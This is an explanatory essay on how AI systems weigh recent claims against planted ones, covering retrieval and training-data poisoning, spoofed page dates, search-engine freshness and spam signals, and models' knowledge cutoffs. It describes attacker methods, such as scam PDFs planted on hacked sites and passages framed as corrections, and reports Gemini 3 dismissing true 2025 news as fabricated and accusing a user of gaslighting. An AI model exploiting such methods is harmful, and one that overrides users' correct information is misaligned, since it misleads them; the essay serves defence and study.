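# How AI systems should weigh new information when some of it has been planted

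## Why does newness count both for and against a claim?

AI systems answer questions about a world that keeps changing, and they learn of the changes from text that almost anyone can publish. Much of the new text records something real. Some of it is planted content, meaning material that someone published in order to change what an AI system learns or says. Every system therefore has some policy, explicit or not, on how a claim's age should count. Its recency prior is how much more or less it believes a claim because of the claim's age, before it weighs any other evidence. ("Believes" is shorthand for the answer that the system would give.)

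Suppose two pages appeared this morning, one with the name of a large company's new chief executive and the other with its new customer support number. Both pages contradict what a model learned before its training ended last year. Most people would believe the news about the chief executive and hesitate over the phone number. That seems right, but the pages are equally new, so their dates can't explain the hesitation.

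Real examples of both are easy to find. Home Depot (2026) announced on 17 November that its board had appointed Richard McPhail as chief executive, with effect from 23 November. Wenk (2026), in *Home Depot announces Richard McPhail as new CEO*, reported the change the same day. Such news is routine enough that Fortune (2026) included it in a weekly round-up of executive moves at large American companies. The telephone number case turned out worse. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, describes how Marcia Hannon had to change flights for a group of six elderly travellers, but the number for Swiss International Air Lines on their tickets no longer worked. Hannon searched Google, dialled the number it displayed and reached a scammer, who persuaded Hannon to approve a $4,500 charge. American Express caught the charge in time.

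The subject of a new claim affects how likely it is to be true but doesn't settle whether it is, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the effect. News of a new chief executive may be more likely to be true than news of a new telephone number, but people plant leadership news too, and companies do change their telephone numbers. According to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob* (2001), a notice from the American securities regulator, Jakob sent a press release distributor a fake announcement in the name of the technology firm Emulex in August 2000. It included the false news that the chief executive had resigned. Several news organisations republished it, and within 16 minutes the share price fell from $103.94 to $43.

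### Staleness and capture

A system can go wrong in two ways. Staleness is keeping a belief that has become false, such as naming Ted Decker as Home Depot's chief executive in December 2026, after he had been replaced. Capture is adopting a belief that someone planted, such as the scammer's number. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle text that contradicts them, concludes from earlier work that evaluators must check both resistance to misinformation and acceptance of useful evidence. Checking only one is not enough, since a system could pass a test of resistance by ignoring every new page.

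When sources conflict, the right remedy depends on the cause. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements among search results by their cause. A search for how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage returns pages with 35, 37 and 38, because the count changed after some of the pages went up, so a system should prefer the newest source. A search for the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* returns both 4 April 2017, which is right, and 30 May 2017, which is when the season ended. In that case, a system should discard the wrong source regardless of when it was published.

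*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two situations by whether each statement was true at some time. "Decker runs Home Depot" and "McPhail runs Home Depot" both meet this criterion, for different dates. The scammer's number doesn't, because it never belonged to Swiss. The criterion works well as a definition, but applying it requires knowing what was true and when, and a system mostly has only pages to consult. An attacker can also write a planted passage as a correction to an outdated answer, a framing that appears in *ToxicRAG* (2026), a study of such attacks.

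Age alone cannot separate real changes from planted claims that appear at the same time. Suppose 100 pages appeared today, each contradicting one of a model's existing answers, and that 80 report real changes while 20 are planted (the numbers are invented). A system that accepts them all makes 20 errors of capture, and one that refuses them all makes 80 errors of staleness. Because an age rule can't distinguish between the pages, the most it can do is accept a fraction p of them at random, which gives on average 20p captures and 80(1 − p) stale answers. Changing p therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

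A cutoff has the same problem. If the system ignores pages younger than a set number of days, raising that number makes it miss more real changes, and lowering it lets in more planted pages. Waiting may still help, but only because it gives other evidence time to appear, such as the company denying the story, a newspaper confirming it, or a site owner finding the page and deleting it.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put the difficulty in a general form. Their system must choose between the text it has fetched and its own knowledge. It scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Let π be the share of fetched texts that are right. Any rule fixed in advance then has the expected score

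S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

where S(1) is the rule's score when the texts are right and S(0) its score when they are wrong. Plotted against π, that is a straight line. The best score open to someone who knows π is a convex curve that never dips below any of these lines. A rule can touch the curve in one setting (a company's well-kept document store, say) and fall well short of it in another (the open web during a scam campaign). "Believe the newer source" is a rule of this kind wherever the fetched text is the newer of the two. It amounts to a guess about π that nobody wrote down.

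Distrusting new pages also makes a system rely more on old ones, which can become outdated without anyone tampering with them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, give the example of American administrative law. Courts deferred to federal agencies under the *Chevron* decision for four decades, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. A system that relies on a careful, honest article about *Chevron* from 2015 will get today's law wrong. Ahmed and colleagues stress that knowing when a document was written is not the same as knowing whether its content still applies. A document can also appear before its content applies, as Home Depot's announcement did six days before the appointment took effect.

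### Training, retrieval and memory

New information reaches a model by three routes, and they differ in who can write to them and in how long a mistake lasts.

The slowest is training. In pretraining, a developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection drawn largely from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of material, which the developer picks to teach a task, a way of answering or a set of facts. The weights don't change after training stops, so the information in them gradually goes out of date, as *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) notes. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which, they say, the training data contains nothing.

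Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by inserting or altering its training data. An attacker who tries this with web text has to put the material where a developer's crawler will collect it, then wait, possibly for months, for someone to train a model on it. If the attack works, the false claim ends up in the model's weights, with no source page attached for a reader to inspect.

Retrieval is much faster. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system answers from documents fetched at the time of the question as well as from training. The search modes of commercial chatbots work this way. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) lists the usual parts as a knowledge store, a retriever and a generator. The retriever turns the question and each document into a list of numbers that roughly captures meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are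 most similar to the question's. The generator is the language model, which receives the question and those passages and writes the answer.

Many systems use a reranker, a model that reorders the search results before the system shows or uses them. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which a first-stage search supplies a list of candidates and a language model reads and reorders them. A preference for new pages may therefore come from the search engine, the reranker, the model that writes the answer, or some combination of them.

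Retrieval is the standard way to keep an AI system up to date, and for the same reason it is the quickest way for an attacker to control the system's answers. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence against planted documents, notes that systems using retrieval trust what they fetch by default. The attacker needs no access to training, only a way to get a document into the collection that the retriever searches. Few people can do that in a company's internal archive, but on the open web a forum account may be enough.

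The last route is memory. An agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a browser) may save notes and read them again days or weeks later. A note may come from the user, the agent's own conclusions or a page it read. If the page was planted, a false telephone number can remain in the notes after the site owner deletes the page, without the rest of the suspicious page around it. A number that was correct when the agent saved it can also stop working later, while the note stays the same.

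Much research on conflicting knowledge gives the model the update, either in its prompt or in its weights, and tests whether its answer changes. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes the harder case, in which nobody supplies the update. Whether the agent is relying on memory or training, it must suspect that what it recalls may be outdated before it will look for new evidence to weigh.

### Who sets the date

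So far we have assumed that we know each page's age. In practice, a page has at least two dates we could use, and they deserve very different amounts of trust.

The claimed date is the date that a page gives for itself, and its author can set it freely. No forgery is necessary. Fang and colleagues describe a long-standing trick of search engine optimisation, the business of getting pages to rank higher: fix a typo or change some formatting, and the "Last updated" line moves to today while the substance stays as it was. The first-seen date is the date on which an outside observer, such as a crawler, first recorded the content. (A patent application that Google filed in 2003 already proposed using a crawler's first discovery of a document in this way.)

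An attacker who controls a page's claimed date can exploit a system's preference for newer or older pages. The attacker writes today's date if the system favours new pages, or a date from ten years ago if it has learned to distrust them.

A first-seen date prevents attackers from passing off a new text as an old one. If a crawler recorded a text on 3 March, the text existed by then, and someone who starts an attack in June cannot produce such a record for a new text. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, use this idea to defend training data. They give each item a "birth date", the time when it became available for collection, which a developer can set to the time when the item was first seen. They assume that attackers cannot set birth dates directly, so no poisoned item has a date from before the attack began.

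Wang and Feizi are clear that the assumption is weaker than it may sound. Attackers still choose when to post, so a patient one can put a page up now and use it next year, when its first-seen date will be accurate but old. An attacker might also block the original upload of genuine material and insert it again later, making it look newer than it is. A first-seen date also doesn't prove that content was new that day, because a crawler may have taken a long time to reach an obscure page.

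A system also needs to date the file itself rather than the website hosting it. Couch-Friedman describes a scheme in which scammers break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and publish PDF files there. The website may have been in a crawler's records for decades while the file is an hour old, so a system that dates content by its host would treat the scam as part of an old and respectable source. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that researchers detected active attacks of this general sort aimed at 374 well-known brands, and that cached copies went on feeding AI answers even after the original posts had come down. Planted pages can therefore stay in use long enough that a system that trusts older content will eventually trust them.

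### Late in the prompt and late in training

Researchers use the word "recency" for two other things, which have nothing to do with when anyone published anything.

A passage's position in the prompt is separate from its age. When a model receives ten passages, the last one before the question could easily be a page from 2019. *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier work for the point that the order of evidence can affect the answer, and Yang and colleagues treat a model's preference for certain positions separately from whether a claim has expired.

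The other kind of newness is how late in training the model sees something. Developers commonly shuffle pretraining text, so a model may see a news story from 2012 near the end and one from last month near the beginning. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, however old its material is. Even when a model has learned a newer fact, it can still give the older answer, which *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines.

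The recency prior concerns only when a claim was published. Publication date is easy to confuse with position in the context and order in training because the three often coincide in ordinary systems. A chat log puts the latest message at the bottom, and a developer who updates a model on this month's news trains it on the newest text last. If such a model then prefers the newer claim, the publication date may have had no effect on that preference.

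## How do search engines tell breaking news from fresh spam?

Search engines had to decide how to treat new pages long before chatbots existed, and a chatbot that searches the web inherits those decisions. New pages are hard to judge because much of the evidence about a page's quality takes time to build up. Google ranked pages largely by the links pointing to them, and links counted for more if they came from pages that many others linked to. A page published this morning has almost no links to it, whether it carries the first report of an earthquake or a scammer's phone number.

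Acharya, Cutts and colleagues (2005) describe dozens of ways to score a page by its history in *Information retrieval based on historical data*, a patent application that Google filed at the end of 2003. They begin by complaining that spammers inflate their rankings and that stale pages sometimes outrank fresher ones. Nearly every sentence is about what a search engine "may" do, so the application is good evidence of what Google's engineers had considered but much weaker evidence of what Google used.

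### Finding out when a page began

To use a page's age, a search engine needs its "inception date", and Acharya and colleagues offer many ways to estimate it. The engine could use the day it first crawled the page, received it as a submission or found a link to it. It could also use the day someone registered the domain, the first mention of the page in a news article or mailing list, the day the site reached a certain number of pages, or the host server's time stamp for the file.

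Some of these methods are "biased", they warn, meaning that third parties who want a better score can influence them. They don't say which. Whoever runs the server controls the time stamp, so that date may be false. Nobody outside the registry can easily forge a registration date, but anyone can buy an old domain. Anyone can also create a mention on a mailing list by sending one email. The date of the first crawl is the hardest to abuse, though a site owner can bring it forward by submitting the page.

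Even an accurate first-crawl date only records when a search engine first crawled an address, and the owner can later replace everything at that address. Acharya and colleagues therefore suggest storing a compact fingerprint of each page and watching for large changes. Changes to advertisements, boilerplate and date tags would count for little or nothing, so a site could not make an old page seem new just by changing its "Last updated" line.

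### Ten links in a day

Once the engine has a date, it can correct for the head start that old pages have in collecting links. The application gives a formula:

H = L / log(F + 2)

L is the page's ordinary link score, F is the time since its inception date, and H is the adjusted score. The 2 keeps the logarithm above zero for a page the engine has just discovered.

Acharya and colleagues compare a page that appeared yesterday and has 10 links with one that appeared ten years ago and has 100. The younger page may deserve the higher score, they reason, because it is gaining links much faster: ten in a day, against roughly one every five weeks. To try the formula on this example, let L be the raw number of links (a real link score is more complicated), measure F in days and use natural logarithms:

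- new page: 10 / log(3) ≈ 9.1
- old page: 100 / log(3,652) ≈ 12.2

The old page still leads, but by about 1.3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. So the formula doesn't produce the result the engineers intended, at least with these inputs. The new page would need 14 links to win. If F is measured in years instead, the old page leads by 2.8 to 1.

The formula is a prior in favour of new pages, and most of its effect comes early. A page that gains no links loses about two-thirds of its adjusted score between its first day and its thirtieth, but only 28% between its first year and its tenth. Spammers can easily exploit this, because a page with 14 links bought on its first day scores higher than a page that took ten years to earn 100.

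### An outbreak or a spam campaign

The engineers write that legitimate pages usually attract links slowly, so a sudden spike may be a sign of spam. It may also be a sign of news. The website of the CDC, the American public health agency, could gain many links quickly after an outbreak such as SARS, which had spread around the world in the year they filed. A spike can therefore justify either raising or lowering a page's score, and the search engine must use more than the speed of link growth to decide which.

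Acharya and colleagues propose several tests. One looks at where the links come from. Anyone can add a link to a guest book or "free for all" page, so links from these pages show only that someone wanted the linked page to rank. Another looks at whether the links seem to have been created independently. On the ordinary web, many people decide separately to link to something and word their links differently, whereas a spam campaign tends to produce a burst of identical links (or deliberately varied ones). A third considers the subject of the search, because spam is more likely on commercial queries.

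They also suggest looking for mentions in news articles and discussion groups, assuming that the news won't mention spam. This is a reasonable way to catch spam that advertises pills, but it would have failed with the fake Emulex press release of 2000, which several news organisations republished.

If the tests leave doubt, the engine can limit how fast a page rises, for example by capping how much its rank can grow within a set period. A cap slows real news as much as spam, so the engineers would relax or remove it for authoritative sources, such as government documents and pages that have ranked high for a long time. The CDC's outbreak page could then rise immediately, but so could anything a scammer uploaded to a government website.

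### Which questions need new pages

By 2007 Google had found that a general adjustment of page scores for age caused problems whether it favored old pages or new ones. SEO Book's *Inside Google's Black Box*, a commentary on a New York Times article from that year, says Google noticed it was weighting age too heavily when its own new site, Google Finance, didn't rank where staff thought it should. The Times article, Hansell's *Google Keeps Tweaking Its Search Engine*, reports that the engineer Amit Singhal told colleagues that simply showing more new pages makes results worse much of the time.

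Singhal's team built a model called "query deserves freshness" that tries to determine when users want new information. According to a passage quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New York Times on Google "Tweaking Its Search Engine"* (2007), the model treats a topic as "hot" if news sites or blogs are actively writing about it. It also examines the stream of Google searches, which Singhal considered an even better guide. Slashdot's *The Man Behind Google's Ranking Algorithm* (2007) gives his reason, which is that in a New York blackout the first articles appear in 15 minutes, but the first queries arrive in two seconds.

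This lets the engine consider whether a query calls for something new, as well as how old a page is. The 2003 application had already outlined the idea. The right results for "world series champion" change from year to year, and an engine could learn which queries are like that by tracking how often users skip an older result to click a newer one below it.

Google described a much larger change of this kind in *Giving you fresher, more recent search results* (2011). The change favored fresher pages for three kinds of search: recent events and hot topics, recurring events (elections, sports scores, company earnings), and subjects where information changes often without being news, such as the best cameras. Singhal, who wrote the post, said that a page several years old works fine for a fast tomato sauce recipe, but a week-old page may be too old for a football score.

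The post first said that the change affected roughly 35% of searches. Four days later Google clarified that this meant at least one result on the page was different. An average user would notice the change on 6 to 10% of searches, depending on the language and domain.

In effect, Google was estimating volatility, which is how often the true answer to a kind of question changes. That is a better basis for a recency prior than the page's age alone, and it probably helps against some planted pages. An airline's phone number rarely changes, so a search for it gives little reason to promote a page from this morning. Such numbers do sometimes change, though, and the one on Marcia Hannon's tickets really had stopped working. Volatility also doesn't help choose among new pages, so a spammer can exploit real public interest in a hot topic by publishing while it lasts.

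Wanting pages from a particular time isn't always the same as wanting the newest ones. Dakka, Gravano and Ipeirotis, in *Answering General Time-Sensitive Queries* (2008), use the example of a search for "Madrid bombing" in a news archive. The most useful articles probably date from March and April 2004, just after the attack, however long afterwards someone searches. Their method splits a document d into its content c and its publication time t. If the two are independent for a given query q, then

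p(d|q) ∝ p(q|c) · p(c) · p(q|t) · p(t).

The new part is p(q|t), the relevance of the time to the query. Dakka and colleagues estimate it by counting the articles that match the query on each day and subtracting the average daily count up to that day. They sort the days into bins from the largest difference to the smallest, and the weight falls exponentially from the first bin to the last. An article from the peak of a story therefore gets more weight than one from a quiet week, even if the quiet week is more recent.

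Across several news collections, this improved precision (the share of returned articles that were relevant) near the top of the list, but precision fell lower in the list. News archives are also an easier setting than the open web, because editors chose what went in. On the open web, anyone who can publish a few thousand pages in a day can create a peak.

### Finding support within hours

Once a search engine decides that a query needs new pages, it has to rank them without the links and clicks it would normally use. In *Time is of the Essence*, a Yahoo study, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2010) looked for evidence that accumulates faster and found it on Twitter.

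Dong and colleagues began with a crude spam filter. Twitter users posted 1,069,309 different web addresses during five hours in September 2009. The filter dropped every address that a single user had posted more than twice, which left 713,178, and then every address that only one user had posted, which left 63,184, or 5.9% of the original total. The researchers inspected a sample of the rejected addresses and judged most of them undesirable. The second rule requires a small amount of corroboration, and like other such requirements, it also removes some true reports, such as one that only an eyewitness has linked to.

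Next they trained a separate ranking model for the surviving pages. In place of links and clicks, it used the words of the tweets and information about the people who posted them, such as how many followers they had. They tested it on 392 time-sensitive searches from a single day. On a scale from 0 to 1, the relevance of the top result rose from 0.588 to 0.720, and its freshness rose from 0.474 to 0.717. (The paper gives these gains as 18.4% and 33.8%, which are shares of the new scores. Relative to the old scores they are about 22% and 51%.)

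One of the searches was for Captain Lou Albano, a professional wrestler who had just died. The ordinary ranking put his Wikipedia entry first and CNN's obituary eighth, and the new ranking put the obituary first.

This result is encouraging because relevance and freshness improved together. It provides less evidence about resistance to attack, since two accounts are enough to pass the filter and nobody in September 2009 had a reason to attack a system that didn't exist yet. Dong and colleagues expected spam detection to matter more as search engines indexed such links in near real time. Clicks are another fast source of evidence. In *Session Based Click Features for Recency Ranking* (2010), Inagaki, Sadagopan and colleagues used recent clicks and how people reworded their searches to improve a standard measure of the top five results by up to 1.57%.

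### Does a page's history give spam away?

The method in the patent application also depends on spam sites having recognisable histories. Dai, Davison and Qi (2009) tested this on 3,926 British websites, of which human judges had labelled 201 as spam. They collected ten snapshots of each site from 2005 to 2007 and measured how its vocabulary changed from one to the next. They also hand-labelled 247 pages and used them to train a classifier to predict whether a site had changed owners.

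A filter that used only a site's current text caught about 58 spam sites, or 28.9% of the spam, and wrongly flagged about 28 honest sites, so 67.4% of the sites it flagged were spam. When Dai and colleagues added each site's history, the filter caught about 89 spam sites, or 44.3%, and wrongly flagged about 48 honest ones, so 65.0% of the flagged sites were spam. Change of ownership was a poor guide on its own, since people sell websites for many reasons, and 88% of the sites it flagged were honest.

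Erdélyi, Benczúr and colleagues (2014), in *The Classification Power of Web Features*, found much less benefit on the same collection of websites. They measured AUC, the probability that a filter gives a random spam site a higher spam score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The rates at which a site gained and lost links, which are close to what the patent application described, scored 0.617. Ordinary link measurements from a single snapshot scored 0.765, and adding the rates lowered this slightly, to 0.758. Page text alone scored 0.893, and the best filters that also used thousands of measurements of how the text had changed over time scored about 0.90.

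The two studies don't really conflict, because Dai and colleagues started from a weak text filter, which left plenty of room for history to help, while Erdélyi and colleagues started from a strong one. A remark about missing data in the second study points to a more basic problem with detecting fresh spam. Measuring change takes at least two snapshots, so a site that appears only in the latest one has no history to measure. These methods are therefore least useful on a page's first day, when it is hardest to judge.

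Erdélyi and colleagues recommend a text-based filter that needs only a few sample pages from a newly found site. However, the websites in their data date from 2006 and 2007, when spammers often stuffed pages with popular search terms. Counting those terms alone gave an AUC of 0.841. This method would probably work less well on spam written by a language model.

### The sandbox

An engine that can't judge a new site could hold it back until it can. For about two decades, many website owners have believed that Google does this to every new site, and they call it the sandbox. Google's staff have denied it with varying firmness. Hobo Web's *There is no Sandbox*, by a search consultant, collects the denials. Matt Cutts, one of the inventors on the patent application, said in 2005 that there was no sandbox, but that the algorithm might affect some sites in a way that seemed like one to their owners.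 He added that the effect didn't apply to all industries and that it kept some spam out. Gary Illyes wrote in 2016 that Google had no sandbox, and John Mueller posted the same but later deleted it.

In 2024 someone leaked what appeared to be Google's internal documentation. It includes an attribute called hostAge, which records the earliest date Google saw any page of a site. According to its description, the data are "used in twiddler to sandbox fresh spam in serving time". Search consultants understand a twiddler to be a function that adjusts results after the main ranking, just before users see them.

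Whether that contradicts the denials depends on what "fresh spam" means. Hobo Web takes it to mean that Google first identifies a site as spam and then holds it back if it is also new, so honest new sites are unaffected. But it could also mean that Google uses newness to help identify spam, in which case some honest sites would be held back too. Cutts's careful answer from 2005 is consistent with both readings.

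The leak may not prove even that much. Search Engine Journal's *Google Data Leak Clarification*, written soon after the documents came out, notes that they resemble the public documentation of a Google Cloud product for storing and searching documents. Former Google employees had said the material looked genuine but hadn't confirmed that it came from the search division. Even if it did, it would still be unclear whether Google used the attribute in live results or only in tests. The article also cites a consultant whose two-post blog entered Google's index in two days. That is weak evidence against a sandbox, since an indexed site may still rank poorly, but the article adds that people regularly report new sites reaching the top ten almost at once. Those reports are evidence against a sandbox for all new sites, but not against one for suspicious new sites only.

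If Google uses hostAge as described, the signal would miss a new scam PDF on an old university website, because it dates a whole site by its oldest page. It also treats all sites from before 2006 as equally old, because it stores dates as the number of days since the end of 2005, with 0 for anything earlier.

### Borrowed reputations and AI answers

In its spam policies, as posted in November 2026, Google says it generally presumes that individual pages, including new ones, match the overall quality of other pages on the domain. This is sensible for news, because a newspaper's report can rank minutes after publication, before anyone has linked to it, based on the quality of the newspaper's earlier work. The same presumption makes an established domain worth stealing, renting or buying, and Google has a policy against each.

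Google's hacked content policy covers spammers who steal a site's reputation, including those who add new pages without visibly changing the existing ones. Its site reputation policy covers spammers who rent that reputation, for instance when a medical site hosts an advertising page about the "best casinos". Google may penalise such pages manually outside the European Economic Area. Within the area, it may instead rank that part of the site separately, so that its pages no longer benefit from the rest of the site's reputation.

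In March 2024, Google introduced a policy on expired domain abuse (Google, 2024). Someone might buy a domain that once belonged to a medical site and fill it with low-quality pages, hoping that the old reputation still counts. Engineers had described this problem in 2003 and proposed a more precise remedy than a ban. A search engine would estimate when the site changed its focus, then ignore or discount all links from before that date. Expired domains can also let attackers insert material into training data.

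Spammers can do without a good reputation by mass-producing pages, because only a few of them need to rank. Google's policy on "scaled content abuse" forbids generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with or without AI. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) relays reports that an update in the summer of 2026 targeted mass-generated AI pages in particular. Google began another spam update in September and completed it in October (Schwartz, 2026, *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*).

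By then, much spam had shifted from targeting the list of results to targeting the AI-written answer above it. On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many results pages, and AI Mode, its conversational search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that this created no new rules. According to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, a company that uses spam tactics to get its brand into an AI answer now risks the same treatment as one that uses them to climb the rankings. The policies also treat fake business contact information as a form of fraud. Google's automated systems try to keep it out of results but don't always succeed, as Hannon's call to the false Swiss number shows.

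Many companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first. There is some evidence that this common tactic now influences AI answers less. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that AI Overviews cited such lists 38% less than before, and that 83% of the AI answers that did cite one left out the company that wrote it. Ray (2026), in *Prediction*, expects Google to act next against mass-produced AI content, fake authors and other tactics for gaming AI answers. If Google is leaving these companies out by design, it is discounting what they claim about themselves, which would work equally well on old and new lists.

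## Why do models sometimes reject true news?

A language model can read the right page and still give the wrong answer, because it also has an answer from its training. If the two conflict, the model may repeat the old answer or call the new page a fake. This happens partly because models have poor information about today's date and how recent their own knowledge is.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

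Developers usually state one knowledge cutoff, but a model can be years more up to date on one subject than on another. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) imagine someone asking for tax advice from a model whose stated cutoff is in 2023 but which mostly learned the 2022 tax code. They call 2022 the model's effective cutoff for the tax code, meaning the date its knowledge of that source actually reaches.

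Their method for finding it needs no access to the training data. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)).

If a model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Text that a model saw many times in training tends to have low perplexity.

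Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the start of every version, dropped the most extreme 2.5% of scores at each end and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is often broad, so they treat the cutoff as a spread of likely dates.

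The method passed a check on models trained on the Pile, a public collection whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020. Perplexity dropped noticeably for Wikipedia versions from that month. The training data for RedPajama, another open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019.

Searching the training data revealed two causes. Developers remove duplicates before training, but their tools miss near-duplicates, so versions of an article that differ by a few edits can survive. The other cause is Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much of the training text. Each new crawl also collects a lot of old material, including other websites' copies of old Wikipedia pages. A model can therefore see the latest version of a page once and outdated versions many times.

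*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge of the news instead, which also works on models available only through a company's website or programming interface. The researchers chose 1,713 questions by hand, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. One is about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looks for dates at which the average score suddenly drops. The researchers count refusals separately, because a developer may have trained a model to decline questions about events that it did learn about.

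Researchers found three different knowledge cutoffs for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. OpenAI declared July 2024, the model gave September 2021 when asked, and its scores on questions about events dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 at September 2023. It declined only 32.2% of the questions about events after that drop, so it usually attempted an answer but was rarely right.

A model's average may also drop more than once. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024 and 0.05 afterwards. The company's declared cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but doesn't indicate the first.

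Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, use verb tense to estimate when a model's training data end. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", while a year far in the future makes "will" more likely. The model's implied present is the first year for which present and future forms are more likely than past ones. Across 13 models, that year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method.

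That comparison slightly understates the accuracy of the perplexity method. For the five models trained on the Pile, the method gave a date of March 2020, six months before the end of the training data. But the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made that month, so the date was correct for Wikipedia, which is what Cheng and colleagues designed the method to measure.

The choice of test matters a great deal. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark for people who test financial strategies on past data, found that the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021. Pęzik and colleagues put the cutoff of the same model more than two years later. The likeliest explanation is that it learned much more about general news than about the facts in the financial benchmark. With the other two tests, there are four estimates for Llama 3.1 and 3.3, all from models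 with the same stated cutoff:

| What the test used | Model | Estimated end of knowledge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of Wikipedia pages | Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 | van Adrichem and colleagues |
| Facts for financial backtesting | Llama 3.3 70B | April–June 2021 | *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* |
| Verb tense | Llama 3.1 8B | April 2023 | van Adrichem and colleagues |
| News questions | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
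| Meta's statement | Both | December 2023 | *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* |

Asking a model what it knows is not a reliable way to find out. Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming to know the financial facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. Models can also understate what they know. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denies knowledge of all events from November 2023 onward, in line with its stated cutoff, and warns that actual knowledge may extend a few months past such a date.

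### What year does a model think it is?

A language model has no clock, so unless the surrounding software gives it the date, it can only estimate the date from its training data. The estimate is usually close to when that data ends.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tracked this guess through the training of OLMo 2, a family of open models. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model's answers varied widely with the wording of the question, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, it always answered 2023, the year its data ended. When the researchers added a fixed number to every year in the fine-tuning text, the answer shifted by almost exactly that number. When they removed all the years from the text, the model settled on 2021.

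A model's idea of the present comes largely from the years in its training examples, which are out of date by the time it is released. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, came out four months after its declared cutoff, and people keep using models long after release.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model's pretraining data included nothing after 2024, and it kept answering that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google results, it called them fabricated and pointed to what it said were signs of AI generation. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that it accused him of gaslighting.

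Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once it was on, the model looked up the day's headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

Other users had similar conversations. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that an earlier version explained away some correct 2025 dates as "likely just a system clock issue on the user's machine". When the user asked about it, the model apologised for its mistake and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

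*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same problem in a more ordinary task. Its writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt (the text the software places before the user's first message) gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In a summary of its reasoning, the model decided it had to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as imaginary.

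### Why a true report can look like a forgery

These absurd answers come from a sensible rule that works during training. No training text comes from after the cutoff, so any training text that describes a later date is a forecast, a story or a mistake. A model that learns to treat such texts as unreal will also reject true reports of later events as soon as people start using it.

Real post-cutoff material also resembles material a model should distrust. Developers test models with invented documents and situations, and attackers try to convince them of strange things. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post about the same behaviour, wonders whether Google caused it by training the model to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. That's only a guess, but if it's right, Google reduced capture but increased staleness.

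Bayes' rule shows that the error lies in the model's prior. Suppose Karpathy's screenshots are 20 times likelier to appear if the year is 2025 than if someone is playing a trick (the numbers here are invented). A model that starts with a 1% probability that it is 2025 has prior odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 99, or about 17%, so the model still concludes that the screenshots are probably fabricated. A model that starts at 95% has prior odds of 19 to 1, which become 380 to 1, or 99.7%.

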